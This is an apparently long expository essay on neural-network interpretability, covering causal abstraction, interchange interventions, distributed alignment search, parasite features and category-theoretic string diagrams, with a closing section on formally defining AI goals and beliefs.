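On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) again but set S to 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source.

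To test the network, a researcher picks the activations that supposedly stand for S, records them on the source, and inserts them while the network runs on the base. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 12, although neither input adds up to 12.

One correct answer proves little, however, because the swap would also give 12 if the activations stood for b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the three hypotheses predict different answers, namely 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares these three ways of adding in GPT-2 small, as an example of algorithms that are only partly faithful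 to a network.

### Which activations stand for which variable?

A hypothesis about a network needs an alignment as well as an algorithm. In the formal definition, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out, an alignment divides the network's activations into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for leftovers. It also gives each group a function that turns its activations into a value of the matching variable. Write L for the network, H for the algorithm and i for an intervention on whole groups. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω do the same for interventions. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

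τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. In a slightly adapted form, a network receives four bits and has to say whether the two pairs show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. Its first layer computes

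h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and does the same for x₃ and x₄ to get h₃ and h₄. Let d = h₁ + h₂ and e = h₃ + h₄, so that each is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. Later layers compute

y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

which is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise. The network answers "yes" when y is 0.

The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the two results. Its variable "the first pair matches" corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, and is true when they are equal. In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input (0, 1, 0, 0), the first pair differs, and h₁ and h₂ are 0 and 1. Copying both into the base run makes d and e equal to 1, so the answer changes to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Copying h₁ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

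Researchers designed that network so that each variable had its own neurons. In trained networks, several variables usually share the same neurons, and then no division into groups works. Suppose the adding network stores S and c in two neurons as

p = S + c, q = S − c

and reads its output from p. The base (1, 2, 3) gives p = 6 and q = 0, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives p = 15 and q = 3. Swapping p makes the output 15, and swapping q leaves it at 6, so neither neuron stands for S. But p + q is 2S and p − q is 2c. Replace the sum p + q, which is 6, by the source's 18, and keep the difference at 6. Then p is 12, and the network gives the right answer.

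The function that re-expresses the activations before the swap is the alignment map. It has to be invertible, so that the network can continue from the altered activations. Here it amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. In a real network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns it:

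1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number k of dimensions for the variable.
2. Rotate the layer's activations for a base and a source, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish, compare its output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
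4. After many rounds, measure the IIA on pairs of inputs that the training did not use.

DAS found a perfect alignment for a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, as in the four-bit example. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that a search over groups of neurons had failed on the same network. DAS also found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But this variable turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words, so the network may not have stored the relation itself.

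*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made the method practical for larger models by learning k along with the rotation. Zhang's *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that the 2023 paper found simple true-or-false variables in Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights, as it did a numerical reasoning task. The alignment held when the inputs and the surrounding text changed.

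### What did restating the methods add?

Geiger and colleagues go through the main methods of the field and express each one as a claim about causal models.

| Method | What researchers do | Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Copy an activation from another run | An interchange intervention |
| Circuit analysis, causal scrubbing | Remove or replace whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant | A model in which two variables jointly determine a third |
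| Sparse autoencoders | Rewrite activations as features | An invertible change of variables |
| Steering | Push activations in a chosen direction | An intervention on activations |
| Purely behavioural tests | Compare inputs with outputs | A model with only two variables |

Sparse autoencoders fit causal abstraction less well than some other methods. They reconstruct activations only approximately, so their change of variables is invertible only if the description also keeps the reconstruction error.

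Geiger and colleagues had to extend the theory to make this restatement. Earlier versions required separate groups of low-level variables, which ruled out the case where S and c share two neurons. The extended theory allows interventions that edit a variable's rule instead of replacing it with a constant. It also defines degrees of faithfulness, so a researcher can say how far an algorithm departs from a network.

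Zhang concludes that the theory "primarily formalizes existing methods". That seems fair for most of the methods in the table, since people were already patching, steering and training autoencoders without the theory. But exact definitions also let people prove theorems about the methods, and the best-known one so far is unfavorable to them.

### Any network can implement any algorithm

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, then almost any object implements almost any program. Others replied that the mapping must also preserve cause and effect. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but the requirement is not enough to solve the problem.

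Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The definition they use covers only swaps of values that some input can produce, as is usual in practice. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
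2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The addition example shows roughly why this works. Suppose the network adds b and c first, but we want it to look as if it computes S = a + b. By the second assumption, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) have different activations at the chosen layer, so we can label the first "S = 3, c = 3" and the second "S = 9, c = 6". Swapping the second S into the first label gives "S = 9, c = 3". We attach this label to activations from which the network outputs 12, which exist by the third assumption. Doing the same for every swap produces a perfect alignment. The labels now contain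 the algorithm, and the network supplies only the last step from activations to an answer. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also trained alignment maps. The language task uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear map, the IIA reached 100% on Pythia language models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the problem extends beyond the cases in the proof.

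Two other experiments make the result less alarming. When the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, the IIA was low. The flexible maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than sentence structure. Sutter and colleagues also followed a Pythia model with 410 million weights through its training. The most flexible map was almost perfect throughout, but simpler non-linear maps became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps came close only at the end. We can therefore learn something about the network from how simple a map can be and still work.

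The dilemma in the paper's title is which maps to allow. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in other ways. Small recurrent networks, for example, can store a sequence by encoding each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. But researchers learn nothing from finding a map that works if they allow every map. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, so linear maps are a reasonable first choice for such models.

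### One small network, thousands of explanations

Even without elaborate alignment maps, a network can have many perfect explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as

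(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

This network is small enough to search almost exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also searched the network for matches to two particular algorithms and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. These mappings paired gates directly with groups of neurons, with no rotation, so requiring linear maps would not have removed the ambiguity.

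XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though going beyond four gates made no clear difference. Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

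The lack of a unique explanation may not matter for every purpose. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and make the same predictions, without needing to decide which is the true one. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation either. For a safety case, though, two explanations that agree on every tested input could still disagree on an untested one, and IIA gives no reason to prefer either.

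They suggest using more of the theory as a remedy. Full causal abstraction requires an account of the whole network, including a reason for leaving parts out, whereas IIA tests only the parts the researcher aligned. Simplicity alone didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Restrict the maps, charge for them, or test them elsewhere

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even allowing only rotations or other linear maps can still give meaningless results. They invented a rule that no competent English speaker or language model follows: singular masculine subjects take "is" and singular feminine subjects take "are". They then found a linear map whose swaps appeared to confirm that the language model Pythia-1b follows this rule.

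A toy version with two numbers shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", and let the model choose a plural verb when v is positive. Both subjects are singular, so v is −1 for both, and the model never uses g to choose the verb. Now describe the activations by g and w = v − g, which is an invertible linear map, and swap g while keeping w:

- For "the man", w = 0. Inserting g = 1 from "the woman" gives v = w + g = 1, and the verb becomes plural.
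- For "the woman", w = −2. Inserting g = −1 from "the man" gives v = −3, and the verb stays singular.

Both swaps produce the results that the invented rule predicts. The map has connected a direction that carries information about gender to one that controls the verb, although the model itself does not connect them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that such features exist for invertible linear maps whenever a network has two directions like these with enough separation between the groups. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

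The invented rule is easy to reject, because the unaltered model says "the woman is". Their other example is more worrying, because it had been proposed in an interpretability benchmark as a plausible account of addition. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B has a carry variable, replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could, with high accuracy.

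The researchers then checked whether Llama needs those two dimensions. Removing them lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Such a small drop is strong evidence that Llama adds in some other way, but not proof, since models can compensate for missing parts. The geometry also revealed the parasite, because in both examples the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, the two directions could line up.

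Another reply is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity, measured for instance in bits of description length. Researchers had the same argument earlier about probes, small classifiers trained to read information out of activations, and never agreed on how large the penalty should be. Sutter and colleagues likewise see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. But simpler maps did start to work as Pythia learned its task, so even a rough penalty would be informative.

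Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer to keep the permissive definition but require more of an explanation. Even a contrived alignment gives perfect control over a network in the cases it covers, so they accept that the network implements the algorithm. But people usually want an explanation that helps them predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If she really uses the general algorithm, she should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows. They also cite a study of language models that judged whether a price lay between two others. Locating the relevant variables helped predict whether a model would still succeed when the question changed, for example by giving prices in Turkish lira.

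This requirement works well against the flexible maps for random networks, which failed on new names. It may not catch parasite features. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects will probably do so in new sentences too, so the false rule would appear to generalise. Removing the direction, as the researchers did with Llama, is a better check for this error.

### When are two explanations the same?

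If one network has many correct interpretations, it makes little sense to compare two networks by comparing one interpretation of each. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a definition that doesn't require choosing a single interpretation for each network. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

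Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in its circuit for the task. Then they ask whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, where "close" means that a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other with little error. If f is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer, the score is

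1 − |2f − 1|

When two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer, the score is 0.

They first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs in RASP, the programming language for transformers, that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the numbers and two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks with the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also picks up partial similarity.

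On the task with two names, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this result holds up, a researcher could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the conclusions to one with 2.8 billion, at least for this task.

The method does not require anyone to state the algorithm, but it still involves interpretation. To make the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found. Their proofs also show that the method gets weaker as interpretations get more abstract. An abstract interpretation fits many different networks, so the similarity of two networks' activations is weak evidence of whether they share it.

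### Causal abstraction on the five tests

Causal abstraction has a more exact meaning than circuit diagrams do, but only if researchers specify which alignment maps are allowed. Otherwise, the claim that "this network implements that algorithm" is close to empty. Readers of a published interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) score therefore also need to know the class of maps.

The theory also has valid rules. For example, if an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, and a simpler algorithm is an exact abstraction of the first one, the simpler algorithm describes the network too. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) restates several versions of the theory in terms of category theory. But the alignments that researchers find in practice are seldom exact, and errors can accumulate. Two steps that each hold for 90% of swaps might together hold for only 80%.

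The algorithms are very short, but a fair count of description length includes the alignment map. In the study of addition in GPT-2 small, the variable for a partial sum took up 256 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Writing out those directions for one variable at one layer takes 256 × 768 = 196,608 numbers.

DAS and interchange interventions have spread well beyond their inventors. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses DAS to look for variables that behave like numbers in a program, and *CAuSE* (2025) uses interchange interventions to train a system that explains in words how an image-and-text classifier reaches its decisions. The vocabulary of causal abstraction has spread less than its methods. For example, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) introduces DAS as a form of activation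 patching.

DAS settled at least one question that the older methods had left open. Some psychologists had argued that comparing relations requires symbols and is beyond neural networks. A neuron-by-neuron search of a network that could do it had found no sign of the symbolic algorithm. Using DAS, researchers found the algorithm and showed that the variable for "same" did not break down into representations of the two objects. The definitions also made it possible to prove that a high IIA can mean little. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training method that pushes a network towards an algorithm chosen in advance.

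Causal abstraction starts from an algorithm that somebody has already thought of, and nobody has a candidate for a whole language model. Méloux and colleagues point out that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test.

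## Does category theory supply the missing language?

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) begins with the step before causal abstraction, deciding how to divide a network into parts. It describes both the parts and the explanations in the language of category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. Category theory's string diagrams look much like tensor diagrams, but their boxes can represent any kind of process, including nonlinear ones.

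### Boxes and wires

An example network has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons. Neuron f computes max(0, 2x − 1), neuron g computes max(0, y − 1), and a last step, m, adds the results.

```
x ──[ f ]──┐
           [ m ]── output
y ──[ g ]──┘
```

If x is 3 and y is 4, then f gives 5, g gives 3 and the output is 8.

A category consists of objects and morphisms. In this example the objects are the kinds of thing a wire can carry, such as one number or a list of 768, and the morphisms are the processes in the boxes. Two processes combine into one whenever the first produces what the second takes in, and g∘f means "first f, then g". Every object also has an identity process, id, which changes nothing and appears in the drawing as a plain wire. The axioms are short:

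id∘f = f = f∘id

(h∘g)∘f = h∘(g∘f)

In a monoidal category, processes can also run side by side, written f ⊗ g. The whole network is then m∘(f ⊗ g). Now slide g to the right:

```
x ──[ f ]─────────┐
                  [ m ]── output
y ─────────[ g ]──┘
```

In symbols this is m∘(id ⊗ g)∘(f ⊗ id), which looks different, but the axioms of monoidal categories make the two expressions equal. The drawing shows that neither neuron uses the other's result, so it doesn't matter which one runs first.

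In *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) sum up the general rule as "only the connectivity matters". A reader may stretch wires, cross them and slide boxes along them, as long as every wire still connects the same points and none turns backwards. Swapping a box's two inputs changes the connections and can change the result, as when 5 − 3 becomes 3 − 5.

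André Joyal and Ross Street proved the theorem behind this rule, which Selinger (2009) states in *A survey of graphical languages for monoidal categories*. If wires may cross freely, an equation between two expressions follows from the axioms exactly when their drawings have the same boxes connected in the same way. So redrawing a diagram never leads to a false equation, and redrawing can prove every equation that the axioms imply.

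The theorem covers only equations that hold whatever the boxes contain. If one box doubles a number and the next halves it, the pair does the same as a plain wire, but sliding the boxes cannot remove them, so someone has to add that equation as an extra rule. Everything a network learns in training is inside the boxes, so the theorem does not cover equations that depend on it.

String diagrams can also show differences that formulas don't. The formula k(g(x), g(x)) could mean running g once and copying the result, or copying x and running g twice. Running g once saves time if g is slow. If g tosses a coin, two copies of one toss always match, but two separate tosses match only half the time.

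Tensor diagrams are the special case of string diagrams in which every box is a linear map. Selinger shows that for three matrices M, N and P, the expression P∘N∘(M ⊗ id) equals a sum over shared indices, each of which becomes a wire.

Parallel wires mean different things in the two kinds of diagram. In a tensor diagram, parallel wires of width 768 and 64 together carry 768 × 64 = 49,152 numbers, whereas in a diagram whose boxes are ordinary functions they carry 768 + 64 = 832. In the second kind, a neuron's nonlinear rule is an ordinary box and doesn't need the bubble that Taylor had to draw around it. This makes the drawing tidier, but the nonlinear step is as hard to analyse as before because the reader still can't expand a sum through that box.

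### Adding the weights

A functor translates one category into another and respects composition:

F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f)

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) uses functors to separate a model's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is a diagram of boxes with labels such as f, and the semantics is what the boxes do. A functor connects the two by sending the label f to the function max(0, 2x − 1). Another functor could send it to max(0, 7x + 2), which gives a different network with the same diagram. Training changes the functor but not the diagram. This description therefore has a definite place for the weights, which a diagram of the architecture lacks.

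Tull and colleagues, at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, draw many kinds of model this way, from decision trees to transformers. They define an interpretation as a partial translation into human terms. For example, a certain wire might stand for brightness, with 0 meaning dark and 1 meaning bright. Every part of a decision tree has such a meaning, but they concede that the parts of a transformer "typically lack any prior interpretation". They recommend building models from parts that have one, but leave open how such models could be learned from data.

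One benefit they describe is the no-influence argument, which says that an input can't affect an output if no path of wires connects the first to the second. In most language models, this proves that later words can't affect predictions at earlier positions. The models' designers deliberately built in this restriction, and the wiring rules out little else.

### Do the parts and the behaviour get the same explanation?

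Gauderis and colleagues build on this definition. Write S for the syntax, C for the semantics, H for a set of human terms, and ⟦·⟧ for the functor from S to C. There are two ways to explain a box. The map I_S goes straight from the diagram to human terms, and the map I_C looks at the function in the box and describes what it does. A compositional interpretation has to give the same answer both ways:

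I_S = I_C∘⟦·⟧

Suppose someone labels a box in an image classifier "edge detector" because of its position, but the function inside responds to colour, so the label is wrong. An explanation based only on behaviour can miss differences in structure. It would be the same for a box that multiplies by 4 and a pair of boxes that each double their input, because they behave identically.

A useless explanation, such as calling every box "a mathematical function", can easily meet this condition. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that a reader could reconstruct each box's function from its description, with an error of at most ε. They add that this recovers the behaviour of the whole network, which is true if ε is zero, but otherwise small errors can grow. In a chain of ten boxes that each double the error they receive and add 0.01 of their own, the final error is 10.23.

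### What an explanation costs

To choose between valid explanations, Gauderis and colleagues apply the minimum description length principle. They treat the function of the whole diagram D as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis:

L(⟦D⟧) = L(I_S(D)) + L(⟦D⟧ | I_S(D))

Since the network is fully known, they prefer to fix how much error is acceptable and then look for the shortest explanation.

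Nobody can count the bits in an explanation as a person understands it, so they replace the first term with an upper bound, the sum of two costs:

L_rep(M) = L(D) + Σ L(⟦f⟧)

L_int(M) = the cost of relating the contents of the boxes to human concepts

The representation cost, L_rep, covers the wiring and the contents of every box. The interpretation cost, L_int, depends on the reader. The bound holds because someone who has the boxes, the wiring and a rule for interpreting them can derive the explanation.

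A compressive refinement is a new diagram that computes the same function but has a shorter description. Suppose one box takes four bits, a, b, c and d, and returns two. The first output is 1 if a and b are both 1, and the second is 1 if c and d differ. A table of this function has 16 rows with two output bits each, or 32 bits in total. But the first output depends only on a and b, and the second only on c and d, so two separate boxes can compute them. Each box needs a table of four rows with one output bit per row, so the two tables take 8 bits. Recording the wiring takes three more bits, because there are six ways to choose which two inputs go to the first box, and this brings the total to 11.

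Splitting a function into two boxes shortens its description only if each box or wire takes few enough bits. Gauderis and colleagues use 16 bits for each in their example. One box with six wires then takes 112 bits, plus 32 for its table, for a total of 144. Two boxes with six wires take 128 bits, plus 8 for their tables, for a total of 136. The split saves 8 bits here, but at 25 bits per box or wire it would make the description longer. Very few functions can be split this way. Of the 2³² (more than four billion) possible tables with four inputs and two outputs, at most 6 × 256 = 1,536 separate into two functions of two inputs.

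Now let M′ be the refined network. Its total cost is no higher than that of M exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M)

Under this parsimony criterion, the new diagram must shorten the representation at least as much as it adds to the difficulty of interpreting it. The two small tables pass easily because "both" and "differ" are familiar ideas. By contrast, a network's training code and random seed are short but extremely hard to interpret.

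The criterion is correct, but it only rearranges the definition of total cost. It also compares upper bounds, and lowering an upper bound doesn't prove that the shortest explanation has become shorter.

### Does simple code mean easy to understand?

The argument now depends on whether compression also makes a network easier for people to understand. Gauderis and colleagues can guarantee this only if the code that measures representation cost ranks networks in the same order as their interpretation costs, so that a shorter representation is never harder to interpret. Under this strong condition, every compressive refinement passes the criterion. But designing such a code would require already knowing which networks people find easy to interpret, which is most of the problem.

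They acknowledge that their optimism rests on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned good explanations, even if the system never states those explanations. Their proofs don't depend on the conjecture, but without it there is little reason to expect that the shortest diagram will make sense to anyone.

They also need the wiring to stay manageable, and they cite a theorem that every efficiently computable function splits into small functions of a few variables each, with the number of pieces growing only polynomially with problem size. That growth may be manageable for a computer, but a person needs far fewer pieces. For example, someone can understand every one of the billions of simple gates in a modern processor and still have no idea what program is running.

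The paper offers a framework but no experiment on a large model. Its only numerical example is a hand-designed linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Written as a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version in which both answers use a shared intermediate box takes 1,824. Removing the unnecessary connection between that box and the colour answer eliminates eight weights and a wire, which reduces the total to 1,744.

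### Causal abstraction as a square

Category theory has more to offer where the theory was already exact. Suppose F and G are two functors that start from the same diagram. A natural transformation τ from F to G is a family of translations, one for each wire, such that for every box f from A to B

τ_B∘F(f) = G(f)∘τ_A

In Englberger and Dhami (2025), *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, F gives the mechanisms of a detailed causal model, G gives those of a simpler one, and τ translates the detailed model's values into the simpler model's values. For each mechanism, the equation states the familiar condition for causal abstraction, that running the detailed mechanism and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the simpler one.

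*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* illustrates causal abstraction with a petition that passes if at least 50 of 99 voters vote yes. The detailed model records each vote, while the simpler model records only the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33. If these numbers are 20, 18 and 12, both models give a total of 50, and the petition passes. Changing the first number to 15 in the simpler model corresponds to fixing the first group's votes in the detailed model so that exactly 15 are yes, no matter which. Both models then give 45, and the petition fails.

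If a model recorded only each group's majority, the square would not commute. The counts 17, 17 and 16 total 50 votes, and the counts 17, 17 and 0 total 34. Both sets of counts produce the majorities yes, yes and no, so no rule based on majorities alone can give the right result for both.

### What did the categorical view make possible?

Much of this work puts known ideas into a new notation. Englberger and Dhami's main theorem shows that their definition agrees with a standard one for ordinary probabilistic causal models. They also describe the search for a sparse autoencoder as the search for a suitable natural transformation, which doesn't make the search easier.

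*Categorical deep learning*, the use of category theory to describe how people design and train networks, is open to the same objection. *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) draws a learning system as a loop. One box takes an input and the current weights and produces a prediction, possibly with an explanation. Another box compares the prediction with the right answer and produces new weights, which go back to the first box. Simple networks, transformers and automated searches for new architectures all fit this picture, so it can't distinguish a system people understand from one they don't. The paper also defines an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, or a mathematical model of such sentences. By this definition, "If it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane" counts as an explanation whether or not the network uses that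 rule.

Gauderis and colleagues name a 2024 paper by Gavranović and colleagues, itself titled *Categorical Deep Learning*, as evidence that category theory is useful for designing models. A typical design rule is that shifting a picture before a layer should have the same effect as shifting the layer's output:

f(shift(x)) = shift(f(x))

This is another square like the one for causal abstraction, and engineers can use it to work out which weights can be shared. But they impose the rule before training, so it can't explain what the network then learns.

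Two results go beyond restatement. The first concerns Judea Pearl's do-calculus, three rules for working out the effects of interventions, sometimes from observations alone. In 2023 Anand and colleagues proved that conclusions reached with these rules on a simplified causal graph, which groups variables together, also hold for the detailed graph. Englberger and Dhami extend the proof to simplified graphs that also leave variables out, as long as no omitted variable directly affects two others.

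The second result is in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, which independently develops the natural-transformation definition and notes that Englberger and Dhami's version needs a correction. It introduces a stricter kind of abstraction, in which every mechanism of the simple algorithm must match an identifiable piece of the network. For deterministic models such as neural networks, it proves when an ordinary abstraction with separate groups of activations is also of this stricter kind. The condition is that the activations that stand for one variable influence those for another only through the activations that stand for the second variable's direct causes.

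This could save a lot of testing. If an algorithm has ten inner variables, a researcher could intervene on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of them, and an ordinary abstraction has to hold for every set. For the stricter kind, the researcher only has to check the wiring and then compare ten mechanisms. But transformers will often fail the wiring check, because the residual stream lets information flow past almost any group of activations. In the attribution graph for the capital of Texas, for example, a shortcut ran from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas". The paper leaves open how many of the abstractions that matter in practice are of the stricter kind.

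We learn nothing about a particular trained network from either result. The best reply is that string diagrams have already been useful elsewhere, after a similar start. Piedeleu and Zanasi point to the ZX-calculus, a diagram language for quantum computing that companies use and that now underlies leading methods for simplifying quantum circuits. String diagrams have also contributed to a provably correct algorithm for automatic differentiation, the technique that calculates how to adjust a network's weights during training.

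The ZX-calculus is powerful because it has equations specific to quantum operations, which let a program replace part of a circuit with something simpler. The general rules for sliding boxes and wires would not be enough. This suggests that neural networks need more equations specific to their own operations. A few already exist. An invertible matrix followed by its inverse equals a plain wire, which is why the query and key matrices of an attention head can vary without changing its scores. For a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero, max(0, 5x) = 5 max(0, x), so a positive factor can move from one side of the neuron to the other.

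These equations remove arbitrary differences between networks, but they don't explain what a network has learned. To explain that, researchers would need equations about arrangements of weights that recur in trained networks and do something recognisable. Category theory would give them a good way to write and combine such equations, but no way to discover them. There may also be few to discover. Engineers build quantum circuits from a small set of standard gates, whereas training can put different numbers in every box.

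### How it does on the five tests

Category theory has the best manipulation rules of any candidate so far, since the theorem about redrawing covers everything that follows from the axioms. Its meaning is just as exact on the network side but much looser on the human side, because H is only a list of terms people are supposed to understand, and two readers could understand "edge detector" differently.

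The diagrams are easier to work with than the symbols they replace. Selinger writes that using them "is almost always easier than reasoning from the axioms". But a diagram of a language model is short only if it omits the contents of its boxes, and a fair measure of its length has to include the weights inside them. Gauderis and colleagues hope to use tensor networks to automate the search for better diagrams, and think these networks could make both error and cost easy to measure.

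The new results so far are theorems about causal models. Nobody has yet used a string diagram to discover how a trained network does something, and such a discovery would count most on the fourth test.

Many researchers in quantum computing and theoretical computer science use string diagrams, but few in interpretability do. Lorenz and Tull, who were among those who proposed compositional interpretability in 2024, also wrote *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. The approach also appeals to people other than its inventors. Gauderis and colleagues are mostly a separate group, and Englberger and Dhami arrived at the categorical definition of causal abstraction independently. But reading these papers requires a good deal of mathematics, which most researchers who study trained networks have had little reason to learn.

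## Does alignment theory lack a language for agents and goals?

Alignment theorists need a way to find out what goals an AI system has. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as its destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. Someone who saw only the flight could also conclude that the drone has a correct map and wants to cause a crash. A wrong map and a harmful goal need different repairs. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough to measure both in an AI system.

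Mathematicians can already write down a goal in at least two ways. Economists use a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, and treat an agent as something that maximises the average of u. Neuroscientists who study active inference use a probability distribution g over observations, and treat an agent as something that works to make its predictions come true. Suppose a creature's g gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1. Setting u = log g gives utilities of −0.11 and −2.30, so the creature prefers warmth in both notations. (Active inference also adds a separate reward for gaining information.)

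The difficulty is identifying the goal of a physical system or trained network. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that one can describe any system with inputs and outputs as pursuing some goal. A ball in a bowl ends up at the lowest point wherever it starts, so by a loose definition it is an optimiser that minimises its height. Definitions of "agent" often depend on terms that themselves need defining, such as "action" and "goal", a complaint that *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) divides an agent into four parts, starting with a goal specification, but calls this "a conceptual decomposition, not a formal computational model" and leaves open what counts as satisfying a goal.

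Researchers disagree about whether better definitions would help. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a chosen model fits the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that formal measures do exist, relative to a candidate utility function. Both can be right, because researchers can measure how well a system's behaviour fits a proposed goal but have no rule for choosing which goals to try. Causal abstraction has the same gap, since researchers can use it to test a proposed algorithm but not to come up with one.

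### Rocketry without calculus

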